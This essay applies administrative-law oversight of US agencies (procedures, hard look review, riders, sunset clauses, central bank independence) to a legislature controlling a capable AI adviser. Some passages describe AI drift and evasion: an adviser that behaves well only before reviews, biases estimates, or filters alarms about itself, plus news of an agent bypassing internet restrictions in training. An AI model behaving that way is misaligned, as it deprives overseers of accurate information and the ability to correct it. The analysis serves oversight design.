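When an agency breaks the bargain that politicians struck, vetoes and the new policy's supporters make the bargain hard to restore, so politicians want to hear of a departure before it happens. Under the most elaborate procedure, formal rulemaking, an agency announces that it is considering a change and asks for views. Often it must also publish a provisional rule and ask again. It then holds a hearing much like a trial, in which interested parties testify and cross-examine witnesses. It also compiles a record of its evidence and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. These steps prevent the agency from putting a new policy into force before politicians learn of it. The agency also cannot safely line up supporters for the policy first, because courts readily overturn a decision that an agency made before weighing the evidence.

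These steps take time. McCubbins and colleagues think politicians partly want the delay, which critics usually treat as a defect. While the old policy is in force, the groups that benefit from it can organise, and politicians can agree to block all departures from it before they know which of them a particular departure would favour. Delay is less useful once they know. In the earlier example, the law is at 5 and the President's favourite policy is 8. If the EPA announces two years ahead that it will move policy to 7, he will be as unwilling to sign a bill preventing the move as one reversing it, though the House and Senate will have two years to find something else to bargain with.

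Deck-stacking means designing an agency's procedures so that favoured groups have more influence on its decisions. It works largely by affecting whose information the agency depends on. An agency can disregard what a well-organised industry tells it if it has money for its own research, can pay for poorly organised groups to take part, and faces lenient judges. But an agency that has little money and must defend every rule before strict judges needs the industry's data.

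The burden of proof also favours some groups over others. When McCubbins and colleagues wrote in 1989, a company had to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous to keep it off the market. (Congress tightened the rules for new chemicals in 2016.) If the evidence showed that 20 of 100 new substances were safe and 10 were dangerous, and left 70 in doubt, the drug rule would allow 20 onto the market and the chemical rule 90. By choosing the rule, Congress can therefore decide the 70 doubtful cases in advance without knowing any chemistry. The rule also affects how many cases remain doubtful, because a drug company has to pay for studies before it can sell anything, while a chemical company may do better if nobody studies its product.

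McCubbins and colleagues also expect agencies to run on "autopilot", changing policy as the favoured groups change their minds. Suppose Congress designs a pesticide regulator's procedures to give farmers a strong position. If farmers start to worry about their own exposure, they will press the agency for stricter rules, and it can adopt them without a new law. If farmers stop taking part, policy may drift, but few legislators will mind because few of their voters will care.

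Some of these mechanisms would work better than others on an AI adviser. A parliament could make itself wait thirty days between publishing an adviser's briefing and voting on the bill, however capable the adviser was. It could also put the burden of proof on the adviser by resolving to leave the law alone unless the case for change was convincing. But someone would have to judge the case, and a very capable adviser might be convincing even when it was wrong. Deck-stacking through information would work least well, because it requires an agent that depends on outsiders for facts, and an AI adviser might already know everything the coal industry and the Sierra Club could tell it.

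### Reasons that a court can check

Judges enforce these procedures, although they usually know less about the subject than the agency does. They can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", and in practice they look at how the agency reached and explained its decision. Lawyers call a demanding version of this scrutiny "hard look" review. One of its main requirements is that an agency give a "reasoned analysis" when it changes its policy. McKarcher (2012) attributes this requirement to Harold Leventhal, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington.

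The Supreme Court adopted that requirement in 1983, in a case about car safety. The federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It reasoned that carmakers planned to fit mostly detachable belts, which many people would leave detached. The justices found that this might be a reason to doubt the belts, but that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. They could see this gap without knowing how many lives airbags would save. They said that a court should not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision satisfactorily.

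At minimum, according to a federal opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), judges need an explanation of the facts and policy concerns behind an agency's decision, and must be able to see whether those facts have some basis in the record. Asimow lists further duties that courts have read into the law. An agency must disclose critical data early enough for people to criticise it, respond to significant comments, and publish a new proposal if the final rule departs too far from the original proposal.

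In hard look review, a judge considering a limit on fine particles can check whether a study contains the figure the EPA took from it, and whether the EPA answered a hospital's objection to the study. She can do this without knowing whether the limit is right, which makes this kind of review attractive for overseeing any expert. But it establishes only that a decision has adequate support, so two quite different limits could both pass.

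Until 2024, judges also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling, they accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was permissible. In that case, the Court had to decide whether a "stationary source" of pollution in the Clean Air Act could mean a whole factory rather than each piece of equipment in it. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

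The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 by six votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts must use their independent judgment on whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency's reading of a statute simply because the statute is ambiguous. The agency can still argue for its reading.

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court took back the interpretation of statutes, which judges are trained to do, but it did not make judges the authority on technical subjects such as air pollution. They still review an agency's factual and policy choices for reasonableness, and Caputo notes that the Court deferred to an agency again in 2025, in a case about environmental analysis. A parliament could divide the work with an AI adviser in the same way. If its instructions tell the adviser to flag any tax change with a "serious"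 effect on poor households, the members should decide what "serious" means, because an adviser that defines the word for itself also decides how much it has to report.

### Does procedure keep agencies faithful?

Asimow accepts that Congress has sometimes stacked the deck, but doubts that the theory explains ordinary notice and comment. He knows of nothing in the history of the 1946 Act to show that any member of Congress saw it as a way to oversee agencies. He also thinks the procedure is badly designed for protecting the bargain behind a law. Groups that opposed the law may comment on the same terms as its supporters, and the advantage goes to whoever is best organised when the agency proposes its rule. If one of these groups raises an alarm, the current legislature responds, and it may not want to preserve what an earlier one agreed.

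Asimow is also sceptical about many of the special procedures Congress has added to particular statutes. In 1977, for example, Congress required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain more clearly the basis for its clean-air rules. McCubbins and colleagues interpret this as protection against further surprises. Congress generally says that such procedures make rules more careful. Asimow suggests that they sometimes console the losers in a legislative fight, who hope the extra work will stop the agency from doing much.

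The direct evidence also counts against deck-stacking. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied comments on a new system for paying doctors under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Congress wanted to shift money from surgeons and similar specialists to doctors such as general practitioners. Balla found that the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall, whereas deck-stacking implies that it should have listened most to the intended winners. He adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways. The study covers only one reform, which used the standard procedure open to all, so it is better evidence about notice and comment than about procedures that Congress has deliberately designed to favour certain groups.

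*Regulatory Analysis Procedures and Political Influence on Bureaucratic Policymaking* (Woods 2018) used a survey of state administrators to study requirements for cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Where these applied, administrators reported that elected politicians had less influence on the content of rules, especially if a proposal had to pass a cost-benefit test. The survey measured perceptions, and the requirements may not have caused the difference. One plausible explanation is that officials can use a long technical analysis to defend a rule against politicians who dislike it. If so, a legislature that required a very capable AI adviser to support every recommendation with more analysis might increase the adviser's influence.

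Bawn's *Political Control Versus Expertise* (1995) explains why a legislature might accept weaker control over an agency. Procedures that tie the agency closely to politicians make its aims more predictable but limit what it learns about the effects of policy. Legislators therefore decide how much independence to allow by weighing their uncertainty about those effects against their uncertainty about the agency's aims.

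A simple formula, which is not Bawn's own, illustrates the trade-off. Let *a* be the agency's independence, from 0 to 1. Let *T* be the expected loss from ignorance about policy if the agency has no independence, and *P* the expected loss from its unpredictable aims if it has full independence. If the total loss is

*T*(1 − *a*)² + *P*·*a*²,

the best choice of *a* is *T*/(*T* + *P*). With *T* at 0.09 and *P* at 0.03, that is 0.75. If legislators become three times as worried about the agency's aims, it falls to 0.50.

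Both quantities might be large with an AI adviser, because legislators would understand the subjects poorly and could not infer the system's aims from its career or party. If *T* and *P* both triple, the best *a* stays at 0.75 but the expected loss triples, from 0.0225 to 0.0675. A legislature could then grant the right amount of independence and still get much worse results than it does from its agencies.

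*An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (1999), by Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo, argues instead that procedures matter because interest groups know things that politicians and agencies do not, and including the groups can bring that knowledge out. This better explains why a procedure would admit opponents, since a legislature may learn more from two hostile groups than from one friendly one. It also allows a kinder interpretation of Balla's result. Doctors facing cuts had the strongest reason to look for mistakes in the new fees, and the agency may have listened to them because some of the mistakes were real.

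These studies give little support to the strong claim that ordinary procedure keeps policy close to the original bargain. More plausibly, procedure slows agencies down and brings out information that those now in power can use.

### Three years for one number

Slowness has drawbacks, as the EPA's latest limit on fine particles shows. In 2024 the agency lowered the main annual standard from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. According to Caputo, changing the number took three years and required the EPA to process 700,000 comments. At five minutes per comment, reading them all would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. The explanation published with the rule ran to 200 pages, although the statute requires a "concise general statement".

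Some of this effort was worthwhile, since the standard affects the health of millions of people and the costs of much of American industry. But much of it was defensive. Asimow explains that a court can reverse a whole rule because the agency overlooked one significant comment, so agencies have reason to answer everything at length. He feared that followers of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would notice that existing procedures served political control poorly and add more, such as cross-examination of agency experts or repeated rounds of comment. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* that additional steps can also favour groups with money, even if they are meant to let more people take part.

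Extra procedure also protects existing policy, so it is not politically neutral. An essay from the Niskanen Center describes a Republican-backed bill that would have required agencies to hold trial-like proceedings before issuing some rules, in the hope of reducing regulation. It asks why Democrats, who usually oppose such bills, do not try to relax existing procedures. A legislature worried about a powerful adviser may welcome a bias towards existing policy, but only while that policy is safe.

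### A safety threshold

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes using administrative law as a guide to delegating decisions about AI to AI systems. Caputo's examples include the threshold at which an AI company must comprehensively evaluate a system's risks. He calls the analysis preliminary and does not test it.

Suppose a regulator asks an AI adviser to recommend a threshold for hacking skill in new AI systems. Companies already test new systems for this skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and any system that scores above the threshold will need a full evaluation before release.

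Caputo would begin by limiting the delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. The regulator could tell the adviser to recommend only the lowest score at which a full evaluation is worth its cost. She could easily see whether it had also proposed an exemption for one company, but she could not tell whether 10 or 30 was the better score. The instruction would therefore limit the adviser's subject but do little to control its answer. The intelligible principle requirement has been a weak limit on agencies too. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since 1935.

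Some decisions could stay with people. Caputo suggests that humans might design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI, or closely supervise AI systems that design them. He also considers it reasonable to let AI set evaluation thresholds if the guidance is clear, perhaps with an accountable person accepting or rejecting the result. These positions are compatible if that person makes a real choice, but Aghion and Tirole's model implies that she will mostly approve whatever she receives if she has no information of her own.

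The regulator could try to keep the value judgment and delegate only the facts. Suppose she decides that evaluating one dangerous system is worth the cost of twenty evaluations. A full evaluation is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a system is dangerous exceeds 5%. The adviser estimates the score at which the chance reaches 5%, and its answer becomes the threshold, whether that is 10 or 30. Although the regulator has made the moral decision herself, the adviser can still move the threshold wherever it likes by changing its estimate.

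Caputo would also require the adviser to give reasons and follow a set process, as agencies must. Courts expect an agency to give its true reasons and do not accept justifications made up afterwards. It is difficult to tell whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, though Caputo hopes that technical methods will eventually offer more assurance than anyone has about human officials. Even without such methods, the regulator's staff could look up the adviser's sources and repeat its calculations, but they may not be able to see everything. Cohen and colleagues point out that the trade-secrets exception in US freedom-of-information law protects technical details of the digital tools that agencies buy from private companies from disclosure.

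The regulator could test the adviser's stated reasons by asking it to argue just as thoroughly for a different number. If it recommends 30, she could ask for the best case for 10 from the same evidence. If her staff find that both cases would survive a hard look, then passing the review does little to show which number is right. Human agencies can write one-sided justifications too, but each takes months and many people, some of whom may object. The review would be much less informative if an adviser could competently justify any threshold within minutes.

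Finally, Caputo would have AI systems consider public comments and respond to them. Affected people often have local knowledge that an agency lacks. A security company might report that criminals had already broken into a hospital with the help of a system that scored only 15. If investigators confirmed this, the regulator would have strong evidence against a threshold of 30 that did not come from the adviser. Of the four safeguards, this one does most to narrow the gap between what she knows and what the adviser knows. It works only if outsiders know something relevant that others can verify, and if their comments reach her.

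### Comments and replies written by AI

Commenting on a proposed rule used to take some effort, so a large number of comments was a rough sign that people cared. That sign was already unreliable before language models. Cohen and colleagues say that powerful companies now routinely run "astroturf" campaigns, which present an organised effort as a spontaneous public response. Language models make it easy to write a different letter for every fake citizen. The loss is limited because agencies do not have to follow the majority of comments.

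A comment that contains a checkable fact is just as useful if an AI model wrote it. If a model notices that the EPA misread a table, others can check the table themselves. AI drafting could even make it easier for a small clinic with good evidence but no lawyer to comment. The waiting period is also still useful because it gives politicians time to react, even if they ignore every comment.

The duty to reply is more vulnerable. A trade association could ask a model for 5,000 distinct technical objections to a proposed rule. If an official needed an hour to answer each one, the replies would take nearly three years of full-time work, so the agency would have a strong reason to let a model write them. A judge applying hard look review would then be checking whether one model had responded adequately to another. The record would look complete, with an answer to every objection, but officials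 might not have read any of the objections or considered changing the rule because of them.

The problem is worse if the adviser that recommended the threshold also summarises the objections to it. The security company's report about the hospital is an alarm, but it would reach the regulator only through the system it was meant to expose. She should at least have a different system write the summary, preferably one from a different company.

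She could also have her staff read a random sample of the comments in full. Suppose they read 500 of 700,000 comments. If one comment in a hundred raises a point that the summary omits, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing it. If only one comment raises it, their chance is less than one in a thousand. Sampling would therefore reveal a summary that suppressed a common complaint, but would probably miss one that left out a single decisive report.

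Commenters are better placed to notice when a reply misses their point. The security company, for example, knows what it sent and can check whether the published reply addresses it. The regulator could therefore let commenters appeal such replies to a human official. Model-written appeals could flood this process too. Requiring a deposit, refunded if the appeal has merit, would discourage that, but it would also deter some of the small groups that models had helped to take part by making comments easier to draft.

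## Budgets, riders and expiry dates

Procedures can slow an agency down, but a legislature can also threaten its money and powers. The US Constitution forbids federal spending without the approval of Congress, which funds most agencies through annual appropriations bills. Congress can add a rider to one of these bills to forbid an agency from spending money on a particular action, such as issuing a certain regulation. It can also write a sunset clause into a law, so that an agency or a power ends on a set date unless Congress renews it.

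How much force these levers have depends on the reversion point, which is what happens if the legislature does nothing or refuses to renew.

### When nobody acts

Suppose 45 of a chamber's 100 members want to keep an agency, 45 want to abolish it, and the other 10 will vote with neither side. Under an ordinary statute, the agency survives because its opponents do not have the 51 votes needed to repeal the law. If the statute has a sunset clause, the agency ends when the law expires, because its supporters do not have 51 votes to renew it.

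An expiry date can also stop a veto from protecting drift. In the earlier example, the President wants policy at 8, so he blocks any correction once the agency has moved it from 5 to 7. But if the agency's powers are about to expire, blocking a new law would leave no pollution limit, or 0 on the same scale. The President would much rather have 5 than 0, so he can no longer hold out for 7. The House, however, wants 2, so it prefers 0 to 5 and will accept nothing above 4. The House, the Senate and the President therefore renew the law somewhere between 2 and 4. This still doesn't restore the original bargain of 5, because the House has less to lose from expiry than the others.

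Annual budgets have a similarly harsh reversion point. Ryan and Minkoff point out in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* that existing policy continues if an ordinary bill fails, but funding falls to zero if an appropriations bill does. Politicians who want to avoid a shutdown will accept provisions they would otherwise block. A 2018 spending act, for example, exempted minor-league baseball players from some labour laws.

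Ryan and Minkoff measured the length of laws from the late 1940s to 2020. Appropriations laws were longer when the politicians who had to consent to them were further apart in their views, but other laws were not. Word counts are a crude measure of policy, but the difference in reversion points would predict this contrast. The tactic can also fail. In 2013 the House tried to use a spending bill to defund and delay President Obama's health-care law. The Senate and the President cared too much about that law to give way, so the government shut down, and the House eventually dropped the demand.

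Some scholars think the reversion point is less extreme than zero, because Congress usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding. Ryan and Minkoff reply that nobody can count on one. Recent events support both sides. Funding lapsed on October 1, 2025, and did not resume until November 12 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The law that ended the lapse let most programmes continue at existing rates until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*. An agency that expects a stopgap has little to fear from the annual budget, because its funding will continue even if it has drifted.

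### Forbidding one action at a time

A rider is more selective. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016) defines such limitations as provisions that restrict the amount, purpose or availability of funds without changing existing law. The agency keeps its legal power to issue a regulation but may not pay anyone to work on it.

In 1999 the EPA proposed to charge pesticide makers more for processing tests of the residues their products leave on food, so that the industry, not taxpayers, would bear the rising expense. The Republican majorities in Congress disagreed and could not expect a Democratic President to restrain the agency, so they added a rider to the EPA's appropriations act that forbade it to spend money on a final rule. President Clinton could have blocked the rider only by vetoing the whole act, which also funded veterans' and housing programmes.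 Congress repeated the rider each year until 2004, when it made the rider unnecessary by writing its own fee schedule into law.

*Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald, 2013) traced 105 riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009. They lasted 4.9 years on average, but half lasted two years or less. One rider, which blocked a rule on eligibility for the Indian Health Service, began in 1988 and was still in force in 2009. Another, about land use in the Columbia Basin, lasted one year. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because some riders were still in force when the study period ended.

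MacDonald (2010), in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, examined riders of all kinds that the House Appropriations Committee put into its bills from 1993 to 2002. MacDonald concludes that Congress uses riders regularly, often to limit regulation and often on prominent issues, and that it uses more of them when it has reason to distrust the President's influence on agencies.

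Even so, 105 riders in two decades is few compared with the thousands of regulations that agencies issued. MacDonald argues that the threat of a rider can be enough to change an agency's plans. That is plausible, but a count of riders cannot confirm it, because legislators have no need to pass a rider if the agency has already given way.

Riders also have a reversion point, because they expire with the fiscal year. Their supporters have to win again every year, and the agency can wait for them to lapse. Riders are better at stopping agency action than at undoing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* found none that seemed designed to reverse a rule an agency had already made. The legal scholar Neal Devins objects that the appropriations process leaves too little room to consider policy properly,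 although he accepts that Congress sometimes needs riders.

The bluntness of riders is partly an advantage for a legislature that understands little of its agent's work. Members must be able to name the action they want to stop, but they don't need to know what the agent should do instead. A parliament could forbid its staff to spend any of the AI budget on advice about laws that regulate the AI's supplier, and its accountants could enforce the ban however capable the AI was. But the parliament could not write a rider against a slight bias in hundreds of briefings on ordinary tax bills, because members would have no particular action to name.

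### Deadlines that bite and deadlines that do not

Texas has applied sunset clauses to most of its agencies since 1977. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each agency, usually every twelve years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. Most agencies survive, often with changes the commission recommended.

The deadline also gives politicians leverage in disputes that have nothing to do with the agency. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had tied the renewal to bills on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

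The effect of an expiry date also depends on who can extend it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several federal agencies to add expiry dates to many of their energy regulations, so that existing ones would lapse after about a year unless the agency extended them. This kind of expiry date gives Congress little control, because the officials who decide whether to extend a rule answer to the President.

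Many federal programmes continue after their funding authorizations expire. Congress often passes an "authorization of appropriations", which gives its spending committees guidance about how much a programme should receive and for how long. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 of these that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress still provided $494 billion in 2026 for activities covered by 512 of them. House and Senate rules can bar spending without a current authorization, but the chambers have often waived those rules.

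Three years earlier, the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* had counted 1,108 expired authorizations, with $510 billion going to activities under 428 of them. Over those three years, the number of expired authorizations rose by 31%, while the funding hardly changed. Congress still controlled the money through its votes on appropriations, but officials have no reason to fear an expiry date when their funding routinely continues after it.

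The latest fight over surveillance was about a deadline with more legal force. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages. In April 2026, plans to renew the law for 18 months and for five years both collapsed, and Congress extended it only to April 30, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026).

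The House then passed a renewal that would have extended the law to 2029, with added checks on FBI searches and an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension as members left for recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, the head of the housing finance agency, was acting director of national intelligence. The law lapsed the next day for the first time (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026).

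The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a court had authorised another year of collection in March. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, an article in a political newsletter. He still wanted the law renewed promptly, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate. The effective deadline for renewal was therefore March 17, 2027, when the court's authorisation expires.

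Senator Mark Warner, a supporter of the law, said in November that Congress could renew it that year only as part of a larger bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups objected because they wanted an open debate on reforms such as a warrant requirement. Adding the renewal to the annual defence bill would change the reversion point, so a member who wanted to vote against the surveillance would have to vote against the defence bill too.

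The deadline also did not ensure that legislators had the information they needed. The March ruling reportedly criticised search filters that let analysts access Americans' communications without the approvals and records required by law. The administration had until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary. In late October two senators complained that the ruling was still secret, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. They suspected that the administration wanted to get the law renewed before Congress and the public learned what the court had found.

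### When a threat to end the agent is credible

Even a sunset that would really end an agent controls it only if the agent believes that the legislature might let it happen. Suppose that the agent is worth *v* to the principal when it does exactly what she wants, its drift costs her *d*, and doing without it is worth *w*. She gains by ending it only if

*v* − *d* < *w*.

If *w* is 7, an agent worth 10 can drift by 3 before the threat of dismissal becomes credible, and an agent worth 100 can drift by 93. With that much drift, the principal gets 7 in both cases, the same as with no agent. The threat therefore guarantees her nothing extra from a more capable agent, because that agent could drift by the full amount of its added value.

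This is the most an agent could get away with, and a well-behaved agent would drift much less. But the formula assumes that the principal can see the drift. If she believes *d* is 20 when it is really 95, she will keep an agent worth 100 that leaves her with 5, which is less than she would have without it.

A good substitute makes the threat stronger. If the principal can replace the agent with a substitute worth 60, the drift she would tolerate falls from 93 to 40. But the substitute helps only if it doesn't share the agent's faults. Suppose two AI advisers are each worth 100 when faithful, but both drift by 50 in favour of the same industries. She gains nothing by switching, so neither supplier has to worry about losing her to the other.

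Partial cuts can also help. Suppose an adviser does ten jobs for a parliament, each worth 10 when done faithfully. The staff could do each job alone, but the result would be worth only 0.7. The adviser is faithful on nine jobs, but the tenth is advice about regulating its own supplier, and there its drift reduces the total value by 12, to 88. Ending the whole arrangement would be foolish, because the total would fall to 7. Taking away only the tenth job would raise the total to 90.7, so a threat to do that is credible. The threat would not be credible if the same drift were spread evenly over the ten jobs, because each would still be worth 8.8, far more than the staff could manage alone.

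An agency may discount a threat from several politicians even if a single principal would have good reason to carry it out. McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress and the President cannot rely on budget cuts to correct an agency, because they must agree on a cut just as they must on a new law. An expiry date avoids part of this problem, because the politicians' failure to agree is then enough to punish the agency.

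A parliament could also renew in stages, letting the adviser's contracts with a fifth of its committees expire each year. The basic comparison stays the same, since each fifth of the work is still worth far more with the adviser than without it. But stages avoid the confusion of stopping everything at once, which would make *w* even lower. They also let the parliament find out what *w* is, because some committees would have to work without the adviser for a while before deciding whether to take it back.

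### Dependence on a supplier

The value of doing without an adviser, *w*, can fall over the years even if the adviser never improves. Suppose *w* is 60 when a parliament adopts an adviser worth 100, and *w* falls by a fifth each year as experienced staff leave. After five years *w* is about 20, and after ten it is about 6. The drift the parliament would tolerate, 100 − *w*, rises from 40 to about 80 and then to about 94.

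Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency. Standard models of delegation assume that the principal can make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Wuttke and colleagues argue that governments buying AI often cannot, because they must accept constraints set by outside vendors, standard products and existing infrastructure. Once AI has replaced human expertise, the lost skills and the money already spent make it harder to renegotiate or withdraw. They describe the result as "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains hide a growing loss of control.

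To see how citizens would react, they surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions human officials did the work. In others AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions also warned that the government would come to depend on the AI, that its decisions would be hard to challenge, or that they would be hard to understand. People then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

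The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.43 when people read the warning about dependence. The share of people above the scale's midpoint rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. The other two warnings had almost the same effect, so dependence does not seem to trouble people more than the other risks. Even the version that mentioned only benefits raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points.

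These answers are responses to a paragraph about dependence, so they don't measure how dependent governments have become. They do suggest that voters might support spending money on a way out of dependence. But politicians may have little reason to spend it early, because the version that mentioned only benefits also raised trust in government, from 3.21 to 3.71. A minister who introduces AI quickly could benefit from that trust and leave a successor to deal with the dependence.

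### Contracts for AI advisers

A parliament can end a contract with an AI supplier more easily than Congress can abolish an agency. Ending the contract requires no new statute, so no president or second chamber can veto the decision. But many software subscriptions renew automatically unless the customer cancels. If members do nothing, the adviser stays, just as an agency does under an ordinary statute. For an expiry date to have any force, the contract would have to lapse unless members voted to renew it.

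The lapse would also have to stop the use of the system. Surveillance under section 702 continued after the law expired because it had a separate authorisation. Similarly, a finance committee's contract might end while its staff kept asking the same model for advice through a ministry's account or on their own phones, even though the parliament appeared to have stopped relying on it.

The parliament should review the adviser before renewing its contract, and the company should have to supply the evidence before the review. The contract could require the company to deliver a record of its briefings and of every change to the model at least three months before the vote, and could end if the record is missing. This puts the burden of delay on the company, whereas the secrecy of the surveillance ruling left it on Congress. The parliament would also have to keep the adviser from helping to draft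 its own renewal terms. Members might still waive the record requirement when the date came, as the House and Senate waive their rules on expired authorizations, especially if they could no longer work without the adviser.

It is also uncertain whom the threat would influence. An agency's officials may lose their jobs if Congress closes it. If Lucau and Voicu are right that language models have no interests, ending a contract can put pressure only on the company that supplies the model. A company with billions in revenue may not retrain a model to keep one parliament's subscription, though it might if many governments set the same conditions. A model that did want to keep its position might behave well before each review and worse afterwards, so some of the evidence should come from the rest of the contract period.

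Suppliers can also withdraw a system. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

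These decisions show that a developer can hold back a very capable system at considerable expense to itself. They are weak evidence that a legislature could do the same. OpenAI had its own test results, controlled the models directly and did not need a vote. It had never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so no customer had to give up a system it relied on. A legislature would usually face the decision later, with less information and with the adviser already in daily use. A supplier's ability to withdraw a system also creates a risk for its customers, because it may do so for commercial reasons unrelated to their safety.

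A working alternative protects a parliament in both situations. The parliament could keep some analysts who write briefings without AI, buy a second system from another company, or run an open-weight model, whose files it can download and keep on its own computers. It should also use the alternative regularly, for example by switching off the main adviser for two weeks a year. Otherwise people may forget how to do the work, and the parliament may find this out only in a crisis.

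Such a reserve can be worth having even if it usually sits idle. Suppose it costs 5 a year and raises *w* from 7 to 40. If the main adviser is worth 100 and faithful, the parliament gets 95 with the reserve instead of 100 without it. If the adviser would drift as far as it could, the parliament gets 35 instead of 7. The reserve is worth paying for if the chance of such an adviser is above about 15%.

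An alternative worth 40 is hard to find. Human analysts may be a good fallback for an adviser that is slightly better than they are, but if the adviser becomes far more capable, their work may still be worth only 7. The parliament would then need a second AI system of similar ability, and it would have to establish that the two were not biased in the same direction.

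## Independent central banks

Politicians can use budgets and expiry dates to bring an agency back in line with what they want. Many legislatures have deliberately given up such tools over their central banks. The US Federal Reserve sets its own budget, its governors serve 14-year terms, and the President can remove a governor only "for cause". Legislatures accept this because they trust the bank's decisions on interest rates more than their own future ones.

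The idea behind independent central banks is older than the US Constitution. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress realised that it would have to "tie its own hands" and place the power to create money elsewhere. In 1781 it turned to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

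### A promise that politicians would break

Suppose a government sets monetary policy itself. It dislikes inflation, but it also wants output to be above its normal level, perhaps because an election is near. Unexpected inflation can raise output for a while, because firms and workers have already agreed on wages. In the simplest model, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%. The government's loss is

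π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²,

where π is inflation (measured from its ideal rate), *y* is output as a percentage above normal, *k* is the output the government wants, and λ is the weight it puts on output. Let λ be 0.5 and *k* be 4.

If the government promises zero inflation and keeps its word, its loss is 0.5 × 4², or 8. But once people believe the promise, inflation of 1.33 would cut the loss to 5.33, so the government will break it. People who foresee this will expect some inflation. If they expect πᵉ, the government's best choice is λ(πᵉ + *k*)/(1 + λ), which matches their expectation only when

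π = λ*k* = 2.

Inflation is therefore 2 points too high. Output is no higher than normal because nobody is surprised. The loss is 12. The government would be better off if it could not break its promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the inflation model in 1983.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this by giving the decision to a banker who cares less about output than the government does. A banker with a λ of 0.1 brings inflation down to 0.4, but he also does less in a recession. Suppose a shock would reduce output by 3% if inflation stayed where people expected it. The government would let inflation rise by 1 point, so output would fall by only 2%. The banker would let inflation rise by about 0.3 points,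 and output would fall by 2.7%.

Carl Walsh showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that a contract could avoid this drawback. The banker has the same λ as the government but incurs a penalty for each point of inflation. In this example, a penalty of 2λ*k*, or 4 units of loss per point, exactly cancels the banker's temptation to create inflation in normal years and leaves the response to shocks unchanged.

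The table compares these arrangements. The last column uses the government's own λ and assumes that shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3% of output.

| Who decides | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government (λ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 15.0 |
| Banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | −2.7 | 12.0 |
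| Nobody (a law fixes inflation at zero) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 12.5 |
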